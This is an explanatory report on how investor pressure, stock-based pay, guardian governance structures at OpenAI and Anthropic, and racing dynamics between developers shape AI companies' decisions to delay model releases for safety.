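Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though that figure is a year old and didn't come from a securities filing.

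Strictly speaking, a bill that a company has to pay either way should not affect its decision to delay a model. A three-week delay costs the same in lost sales whether or not the company has signed a contract for a data centre.

The contracts make it hard for Anthropic to shrink. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven agreements, together worth $630 billion, in the company's original filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. A company that rents its computers by the month can rent fewer in a slow year, but Anthropic would still owe the money. If sales disappointed for long enough, it would run out of cash.

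By signing contracts that assumed rapid growth, executives have made a long pause very expensive, and far more dangerous for the company than a short delay, perhaps without meaning to. Anthropic's available money in September covered the next year's commitments twice over, so three extra weeks of testing would not threaten it, but two or three years of deliberately slow progress might.

### Growth built into the price

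Before the listing, Tully reported an expected valuation for Anthropic of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, which is more than 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. At that price, investors are paying for future growth as well as the present business, so news about growth can move the price a lot.

A standard valuation formula shows how a small cut in expected growth can greatly reduce a company's value. The company is worth *C*/(*r* − *g*), where *C* is next year's payment to its owners, *r* is the return investors require, and *g* is the rate at which the payments will grow forever. With a required return of 10% and growth of 6%, the company is worth 25 times next year's payment. If investors lower their growth estimate to 5%, it is worth 20 times that payment, a fifth less, although the payment itself hasn't changed. For a $1.8 trillion company, the loss would be $360 billion.

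The formula is too crude to value a company that grows by half in three months, but such a company's value is sensitive to news about its growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls third-quarter growth of about 45% disappointing and estimates from prediction markets that the news reduced Anthropic's value by about 4%. At a valuation of $1.8 trillion, that is $72 billion, or more than a year's revenue. Mowshowitz thinks the drop would have been larger if traders had not already known that the quarter was weak.

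How much shareholders lose from a delay depends mainly on what they infer from it. The share price may barely move if they believe that a model needs three more weeks of testing, but they could lose far more than the value of three weeks' sales if they suspect that the company is falling behind its rivals. A disaster that led investors to expect lawsuits, strict regulation or fewer customers would also lower expected growth, so a high valuation can make a board more careful about harms that would also hurt the company.

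Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, its stock price will react and investors will then have reason to press the company. Amodei answered that the company will take as long as it needs to be confident that its systems are safe. It is too early to tell whether either statement will hold, because Anthropic has been a listed company only since November 19, 2026.

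### Pay in shares

AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, so employees share investors' worries. OpenAI's share-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter, about a quarter of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). NPR puts the holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, although individual amounts must vary enormously. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of this wealth still depends on the share price. If a postponed release cut that price by 5%, the average holding would fall by about $2.2 million on paper.

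An engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing therefore has a personal reason to hope it doesn't, and so do the colleagues who would have to agree. This incentive matters even if nobody threatens them.

Shares can also make people more careful. Someone who has to hold them for years would lose money if a scandal broke three years from now, while a cash bonus for launching on time would be unaffected. But the share price falls only if the company loses something, so paying people in shares also gives them shareholders' indifference to harms the company will never pay for. Wealth also makes protest easier, because an employee with $44 million can afford to resign.

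### Who can walk away

Investors are unlikely to be able to vote out Anthropic's leaders, because a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's filing. But unhappy investors can sell, and suppliers can also put pressure on the company. Anthropic's non-voting shares belong mainly to what it calls strategic business partners, and Tully lists Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX among Anthropic's partners in the big computing contracts. SpaceX also owns xAI, a direct competitor. A supplier that lost confidence in Anthropic's growth could offer its next data centre to someone else.

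Staff can also leave, taking knowledge that a rival would pay for. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A board with the legal right to slow a company down may still lose its best researchers to a faster one. This pressure is hard to document because an executive who expects people to leave may drop a proposal before anyone outside hears of it.

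### Shareholders who own everything

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's investors also have reason to care about losses at other companies. A pension fund or index fund typically owns shares in nearly every large company. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital chain, a bank and an airline, the fund loses money on all three. Legal scholars, writing largely with climate change in mind, have argued that diversified shareholders should therefore want each company to limit the damage it does to the others.

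The hypothetical company that would bear only a tenth of the harm refused a three-week delay that would have cost it $60 million and prevented $100 million in expected harm. Suppose that listed companies together would bear half the harm, and that the company's listed rivals would gain $20 million of the business it lost by waiting. A fund that owns the same fraction of every listed company should then want the delay, because the delay would save those companies $50 million in total and cost them $40 million.

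The result depends on who gets hurt. If the victims are mostly pensioners losing their savings to scams, the fund's portfolio loses little. The fund also owns chipmakers, data centres and businesses that expect to save money with AI, so it may gain more from fast AI development than it loses from accidents. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicts that most institutional investors will in effect own the whole group of connected AI companies. They would then have no reason to care which company wins, but they would still have reason to want the industry to grow quickly.

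### How shareholders have voted

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and the results are a rough test of whether diversified investors want more caution. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The highest support in 2026 was 18.4%, for a proposal at Amazon requesting a report on whether AI and data centres would stop the company from meeting its climate targets. The same proposal had won 20.1% a year earlier.

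Alphabet's investors voted down three AI proposals in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* puts support at 12.4% for a proposal requesting a report on the risks of the data used to train AI, and at 14.3% for one requesting an independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights. Fortune (2024) reported that a proposal on AI and misinformation won 21% at Microsoft in December 2023, but that was before support fell at the other companies.

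Founders' votes badly distort some of these figures. Glass Lewis reports that the founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet while owning less than 20% of either company's economic value, because some of their shares carry ten votes each. These founders also have an unusually large share of their wealth in one company, so the argument about diversified shareholders applies least to the people with the deciding votes.

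To estimate support among outside shareholders, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that insiders voted all the ten-vote shares against the shareholder proposals, and excludes those votes. The training-data proposal received about 1.5 billion of the 12.4 billion votes cast, or 12.2%. Excluding 8.4 billion insider votes leaves 4 billion, which raises support to 37.6%. *Meta AGM Results* makes the same adjustment for the shares of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder.

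| 2026 proposal | Support as cast | Estimate without founders' or insiders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: give the audit committee formal oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta: report on data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

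The Alphabet estimates are upper limits. If any insider abstained or voted in favour, support among the other shareholders was lower than the table shows.

The founders' votes decide the outcome, but even on these generous figures, outside investors alone would not have passed any of the proposals for more oversight of AI. These investors are willing to oppose management when they care enough. By the same method, about 96% of them at Alphabet and 85% at Meta wanted to abolish the founders' extra votes.

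Such a majority did exist at Meta in 2024. Open MIC calculated in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) that a proposal on AI misinformation won 56.3% of independent votes at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. By 2026, the comparable figure at Alphabet was at most 28.6%. The proposals and counting methods differ somewhat, but the fall is too large to dismiss. It came as AI was becoming more capable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that diversified owners push for caution as the danger grows.

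Investors may have other reasons to vote no. Glass Lewis thinks they are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. Large funds can also raise their concerns with management privately instead. None of the AI proposals at Alphabet or Meta in 2026 asked the company to delay a model, so the votes show investors' appetite for reports and committees and are only indirect evidence about release dates.

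Litigation may have achieved more at Alphabet than shareholder voting. When Alphabet's board opposed the audit-committee proposal, it pointed to a Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote. But Alphabet had already agreed to set up such a committee earlier in 2025, when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations. That suit concerned the directors' duty to monitor. The committee met once in 2025, which does not show that Alphabet added safeguards to its products.

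### Earnings targets and injured workers

There is little direct evidence that investors slow down AI safety work, and much of it consists of predictions by people such as Tallarita. Researchers have better data on factories and warehouses, where companies must record injuries.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared workplace injury records with analysts' earnings forecasts. They used 14 years of data from the US workplace safety regulator, according to EHS Today's *Financial Goals Directly Impact Employee Safety* (2017). Companies that met a forecast or just beat it had significantly higher rates of injury and illness than companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Ozel put the increase at 10% to 15%.

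The study is persuasive because it compares companies on both sides of the target. Injuries should have been most common at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts if they simply rose when business was good, or at companies that missed if they rose when money was short. They instead peaked just above the target, which suggests that some managers cut corners to reach it. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending at the companies with more injuries. However, they could not assign earnings targets at random, so some other difference between the companies might explain part of the result.

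Caskey and Ozel found that the effect was weaker among companies whose insurance premiums rose more steeply with injury claims, and among those that did more business with the government, which can refuse contracts to unsafe firms. This is what one would expect if managers take a harm more seriously when their company bears more of its cost.

Attention from investors can also protect workers. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. These companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. A company that many analysts follow may be safer in general and still take risks in a quarter when it is about to fall just short of a forecast.

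Both studies concern harm that happens often, that a regulator counts and that falls on the company's own workers. When an AI company skips a week of testing, usually no harm follows, and if it does, the victims may be strangers who can't trace it to the model. AI companies could therefore be more tempted to neglect safety than warehouse operators are. On the other hand, one bad release can attract worldwide news coverage that a warehouse injury would not.

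The 10% to 15% figure should not carry over to AI companies, and stock market pressure can't fully explain their delays. OpenAI's employees were warning about its security before late 2022, even though the company has never had public shareholders or a quarterly forecast to beat. Anthropic now has both, so after a few years of results, researchers could check whether it releases models with less testing in quarters when it is close to missing a forecast.

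## Ownership structures meant to protect a safety mission

Investors' impatience matters less if someone else has the final say. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people with little or no money at stake can overrule investors or choose directors who will. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls these people "guardians". Guardians choose their own successors and decide, directly or indirectly, how much profit the company gives up for its mission. Anthropic chose this arrangement, while OpenAI ended up with it because it began as a nonprofit. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, Ben & Jerry's, that has set guardians so sharply against its investors.

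To stop a dangerous release, the people charged with protecting a company's safety mission have to learn about it in time and have the legal power to block it. They also have to withstand the reaction of staff and investors, which has proved the hardest part.

### How each structure allows a refusal

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors usually elect each other. If it controls a business, its directors can order the chief executive to hold back an unsafe product, and can replace one who refuses. The investors in the business have no vote. If the directors neglect the mission, the state's attorney general can take them to court, but donors and the public usually can't.

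Donations funded OpenAI from 2015 until 2019, when it moved its business into a subsidiary that could accept investment, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company, which meant investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit parent. With a cap of 100 times, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

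The cap weakens investors' reasons to object only once profits are enormous, and it gives nobody the power to refuse anything. Below the cap, an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to these investors as to any other shareholder, so they have just as much reason to object to a three-month delay. OpenAI did warn them that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The directors can vote to hold back a profitable model because it might hurt people outside the company. Delaware law protects that decision much as the business judgment rule protects an ordinary board's decisions.

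These directors, by contrast, can give up profit openly and repeatedly without a business reason. But the law equally protects directors who put profit first, because it doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. Fried and Reiter point out that a board could give profit a weight of 20% or 33%, and presumably it could also choose 90%. Shareholders normally elect the board, so this legal form alone leaves power with the people most likely to want an early release.

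Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's safety mission. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. The serving trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, so if the board let a dangerous release go ahead, the trustees could replace the directors they elected with more cautious ones, but they couldn't stop the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

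| | Who appoints directors | Who can sue over the mission | Who can change the rules | What guardians learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | The nonprofit's directors elect each other | State attorneys general | The nonprofit's directors, unless an attorney general objects | What management tells them |
| Public benefit corporation without guardians | Shareholders | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less | Usually a majority of shareholder votes | No guardians; shareholders get a report at least every two years |
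| OpenAI since October 2025 | The nonprofit foundation | Attorneys general; shareholders with 2% | The foundation can veto a new mission; attorneys general can object to changes in its control | A safety committee reviews how the company develops and releases models |
| Anthropic since its listing | The trust chooses a majority, the founders normally the rest | Shareholders with enough stock | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Before the listing, five days' notice of certain major transactions |

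People harmed by a model can't sue over the mission at any of these companies. At OpenAI, a public official can sue on their behalf. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, and its advisers say that large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce its terms. It is odd to give stockholders this role, because the trust may have to act against their interests.

### OpenAI's board against its staff

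In November 2023 the nonprofit's six board members were Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. At noon on November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman by video call that they were dismissing him. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, had only a few minutes' notice.

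OpenAI's directors had strong formal power because neither investors nor employees had a vote. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital still pressed them to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

On November 19 the board appointed a second interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first picked to replace him. On November 22 the directors gave in, and Altman came back as chief executive. Of the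 six people on the board before his removal, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

The board lost even though no court overturned Altman's dismissal, because its power to choose the chief executive had little effect without people willing to work for its choice. Many employees were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake, since they owned part of the business.

The crisis is a less direct test of safety oversight than it looks. Fried and Reiter draw on press reports that the directors worried Altman was commercialising products too quickly. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns. If the review is right, the directors were not trying to block a particular product. Employees might have reacted quite differently if the directors had delayed one model by three months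 and shown them worrying test results. Still, dismissing the chief executive is the last resort under all of these structures, and here it failed within five days.

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fried and Reiter, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards, so it could not have stopped the release, whatever its legal powers.

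### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with no profit cap. The nonprofit would keep a large stake but lose control. Money seems to have been at least part of the motive, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to approve any loss of control, and after talking to them OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

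OpenAI's revised structure was approved that October. Investors got the limit on their returns removed, while two state officials kept the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, started with 26% of the shares but appoints every director of the company. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but the Foundation can appoint their replacements.

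The company's charter goes further than public benefit corporation law by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. This power is more practical than what the old board had in 2023, because the committee can hold back one model without dismissing anyone.

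The committee still has to choose to intervene. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's own framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to overrule a decision management has made or is about to make, and it can't act on a staff complaint that gets no further than the executives.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the final deal protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did, but says of the directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees at Anthropic, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's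 board meetings without a vote. Both can learn about the business without owing duties to its shareholders.

The Foundation also gains from OpenAI's profits, and its directors can give that money to causes they favour. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the directors a little less willing to sacrifice profit. A director who wants to fund medical research may find it easier to approve a lucrative release, even if personal gain plays no part in the decision.

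Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 to hold it to its original purpose, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a founding agreement. He dropped the case and filed a similar one that August. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. That leaves the attorneys general as the main outsiders who can enforce the mission, and Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, means or political clout to do it well. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the deal.

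### Anthropic's structure at its listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 without giving the buyers much say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Those matters include the election of every director the trust does not choose. The extra votes were new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that they were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

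The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, but figures in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the shares and the same voting power. The pledge means they have less to gain personally from an early release, although, like OpenAI's Foundation, they may want more money to give away.

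If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their special share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. A dispute among the founders over safety could therefore let investors decide a vote, even though the structure is supposed to limit their influence. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

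Anthropic warns buyers of its stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports a further warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors that it has to balance their financial interests against its public purpose, and that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

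Shareholders who buy after reading such warnings will find it hard to argue that they were deceived if a delay later costs them money. The warnings are still milder than OpenAI's old advice to think of an investment as a donation. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible.

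The trust elects four of the seven directors, but its majority is not secure. In April 2026 one of the four was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. If a founder in a trust seat sided with the three directors whom the founders elect, they would outvote the trust's other three directors four to three. The trustees could apparently remove their own appointee at any time, but they would have to be prepared for an open conflict with the founders.

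At the time of the filing, the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. All are accomplished, but none is known mainly for AI safety research, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees would probably need outside help to dispute executives' claims that a model was safe.

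The power to overrule the trust also seems to have changed hands. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, a power they call a "kill switch". The required majority was secret, but outside investors held much of the stock. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and the employees, who get a special class of voting shares, can now overrule the trust if they act together.

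If that is right, public investors can no longer remove the trustees, but Anthropic's staff and leaders can. The same two groups at OpenAI defeated its board in 2023. Anthropic's employees also have a lot of money in its shares, so they would not be neutral judges of a trustee who wanted to delay the company's best model.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, also told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Without one, executives could release such a model before the board had decided, even if the trust had got every board member it wanted.

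### Guardians who do too little

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three present AI as too important to leave to corporate incentives. Yet Lévesque concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interests. AI is expensive to build, so each company needs funders, who can set conditions.

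SoftBank's demand is a good example, since a company that didn't need the money could have kept its cap. Anthropic's decision to relax a safety commitment in response to competition is another, as is Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus. Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that the motto was not legally binding and that critics accuse Google of abandoning it.

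Lévesque's comparison is useful because the three companies have such different legal forms. If they behave alike anyway, legal form probably matters less than the market they share. But three companies is a small sample, and outsiders can't observe most of what would distinguish them. For example, outsiders couldn't tell a board that quietly made executives run another month of tests from one that did nothing.

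The phrase "any tension" is also too strong. OpenAI and at least one major investor wanted to loosen the old structure, and the nonprofit kept control because public officials insisted on it. A protection seems more likely to survive if someone who doesn't need the investors' money has the power to defend it.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may give in to investors, but worry more about what happens when they don't. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own members and protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years, any disputes stayed private.

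In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They believed the sales conflicted with the brand's mission. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and lawsuits followed. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. Some of that fall surely had other causes, including an unpopular bid for a consumer health business in January 2022.

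The directors didn't get what they wanted. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company a permanent right to sell the ice cream, which was more than it had before. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business, and the new owner imposed term limits and a code of conduct. By early 2026 all the independent directors had left the board, and they are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board removed Altman and nearly destroyed the company, but he returned and most of the directors who had removed him left. Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports describe as among the more safety-minded leaders, later founded competing companies. According to Gioino, neither gave guardians power over investors at the new company.

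Some companies have long had similar arrangements. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. But the trust needs profits to pay for a school, and the foundation needs them to pay for medical research, so their interests mostly match those of investors. OpenAI's Foundation may have to stop the company from making money, so the comparison does little to reassure Fried and Reiter.

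Fried and Reiter base their case against guardians on two failures, one of which was about a boycott rather than a dangerous product. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts. The claim about OpenAI's safety is harder to establish, and Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well" have become less safe. Nobody knows how safe it would have become if the board had left Altman in place, and a safety-minded researcher who leaves OpenAI may do equally useful work elsewhere.

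Lévesque's complaint and theirs can both be true of the same guardians. A board with few powers short of dismissing the chief executive will tolerate a lot before taking such a drastic step, and may then take it at the worst possible moment. OpenAI's safety committee has a better chance of avoiding this because it can hold back a single model.

Even sensible guardians may achieve little if only one or two companies have them. Fried and Reiter argue that a competitor without guardians will rush to sell whatever those companies decline to sell.

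### What a success would look like

The lawyers who advised on Anthropic's trust, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, answer the charge of recklessness by pointing to the stockholders' power to overrule the trust, which they call a failsafe. The majority required was designed to rise as the company's technology grew more powerful, so that the trust would become harder to remove when it mattered most. Fried and Reiter think this power makes Anthropic's arrangement safer for investors than OpenAI's. They also expect that stockholders would leave the guardians alone if humanity were really in danger. These assessments describe the structure before the listing, and they are less reassuring now that insiders seem to hold the power to overrule the trust.

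Guardians may also be useful even if they never veto anything. Fried complained to Gioino that having to win over the trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, but people who think AI companies move too fast may see this delay as a benefit. The founders' special share also helps, because it lets Dario Amodei postpone a model without worrying that shareholders will vote him out. However, the share doesn't make the founders cautious, and it would protect them equally well if they were reckless.

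Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. A refusal by the guardians would count as a success for the structure only if management had wanted to go ahead, the company lost serious money by stopping, the danger was mostly to outsiders, and the guardians kept their positions afterwards.

It would be evidence that OpenAI's safety committee can constrain the company if the committee halted a model that had passed the company's own thresholds, held it for two months while a rival sold a similar one, and still had the same members a year later. At Anthropic, it would be evidence of the trust's power if the trust replaced a director who had voted for a dangerous release that the founders supported, and the founders and employees didn't overrule it. A delay that Amodei chose would be good news, but it would be evidence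 about him and the founders' share, not about the trust.

Years without a visible refusal would be harder to interpret, because executives may drop a risky plan when they expect a veto, and nobody outside the company would hear about it. OpenAI and Anthropic could help outsiders judge by publishing how often their guardians asked for changes, what the changes were, and how long the changes delayed each release. If the guardians had asked for no changes across dozens of releases, Lévesque's view would look much stronger.

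According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing makes clear that the company will slow the advance of AI capabilities only if the rest of the industry does too.

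## Competition between developers

Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone makes sense if its rivals would gain most of what it gave up. How much they would gain depends on what the companies are competing for. In ordinary competition for customers, a company that releases a product three weeks late loses roughly three weeks of sales. In a race, coming first is worth much more than coming second, so a company that is three weeks late can lose the prize.

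When companies are racing each other, even full liability for harm may not be enough to make them delay a release. Under full liability, the invented company would give up $60 million for a three-week delay that prevents $100 million in expected harm. Now suppose it is also racing for a dominant position worth $20 billion, and the delay lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point. Waiting then costs it another $200 million in expected value, which a rival gains, so it will release on schedule even if it has to pay for all the harm.

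An early lead in AI might last for several reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, that customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits, and that a company with the best internal model can use it to build the next one. But OpenAI had a big head start with ChatGPT, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported more revenue than OpenAI, so being first with a popular chatbot evidently didn't secure a lasting lead. People who see AI development as a race mostly expect the decisive period to come later, when AI does most of the research and a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Executives who share that expectation will hurry even if it is wrong.

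### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models the basic trade-off between safety and speed. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

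A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a safe win by another team is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable any of the *n* teams is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if μ/(*en*) is above 1.

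With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. For companies, a rival's victory is probably less bad than a disaster, since their founders would still be alive and rich. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Two teams would then take every precaution, but five would still accept a 50% chance of disaster.

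Competing teams are less safe when they know more about each other. If two bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The weaker team can work out how much safety it has to give up to overtake the stronger one, and the stronger team gives up enough of its own safety to discourage the weaker one from trying.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Working faster improves a company's own chances of winning the race at the others'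 expense, while its safety work protects everyone.

Once the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect to lose from it. Suppose, as an invented example, that two companies are racing to build AGI and are equally likely to win. Success is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $100 billion. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, and each company expects to lose $10 billion (0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). If one drops out, the other hurries less and the chance of catastrophe falls to 30%, but the company that dropped out can no longer win anything and expects to lose $30 billion. Both therefore stay in, although both would be better off if neither built AGI.

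In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar dynamic, a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss, but it argues that well-designed liability could deter them.

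The argument assumes that the catastrophe would also hurt companies that stayed out of the race. A disaster that wrecks the economy would do so, but a company that declines to build a product that helps scammers loses nothing when another company builds it. Racing at a loss is therefore a poor explanation for why AI companies are slow to act on most of the warnings they receive.

Economists also disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The 2026 result assumes that the pool of resources stays fixed as more companies join, so a new developer that brings its own money and computers may have a different effect.

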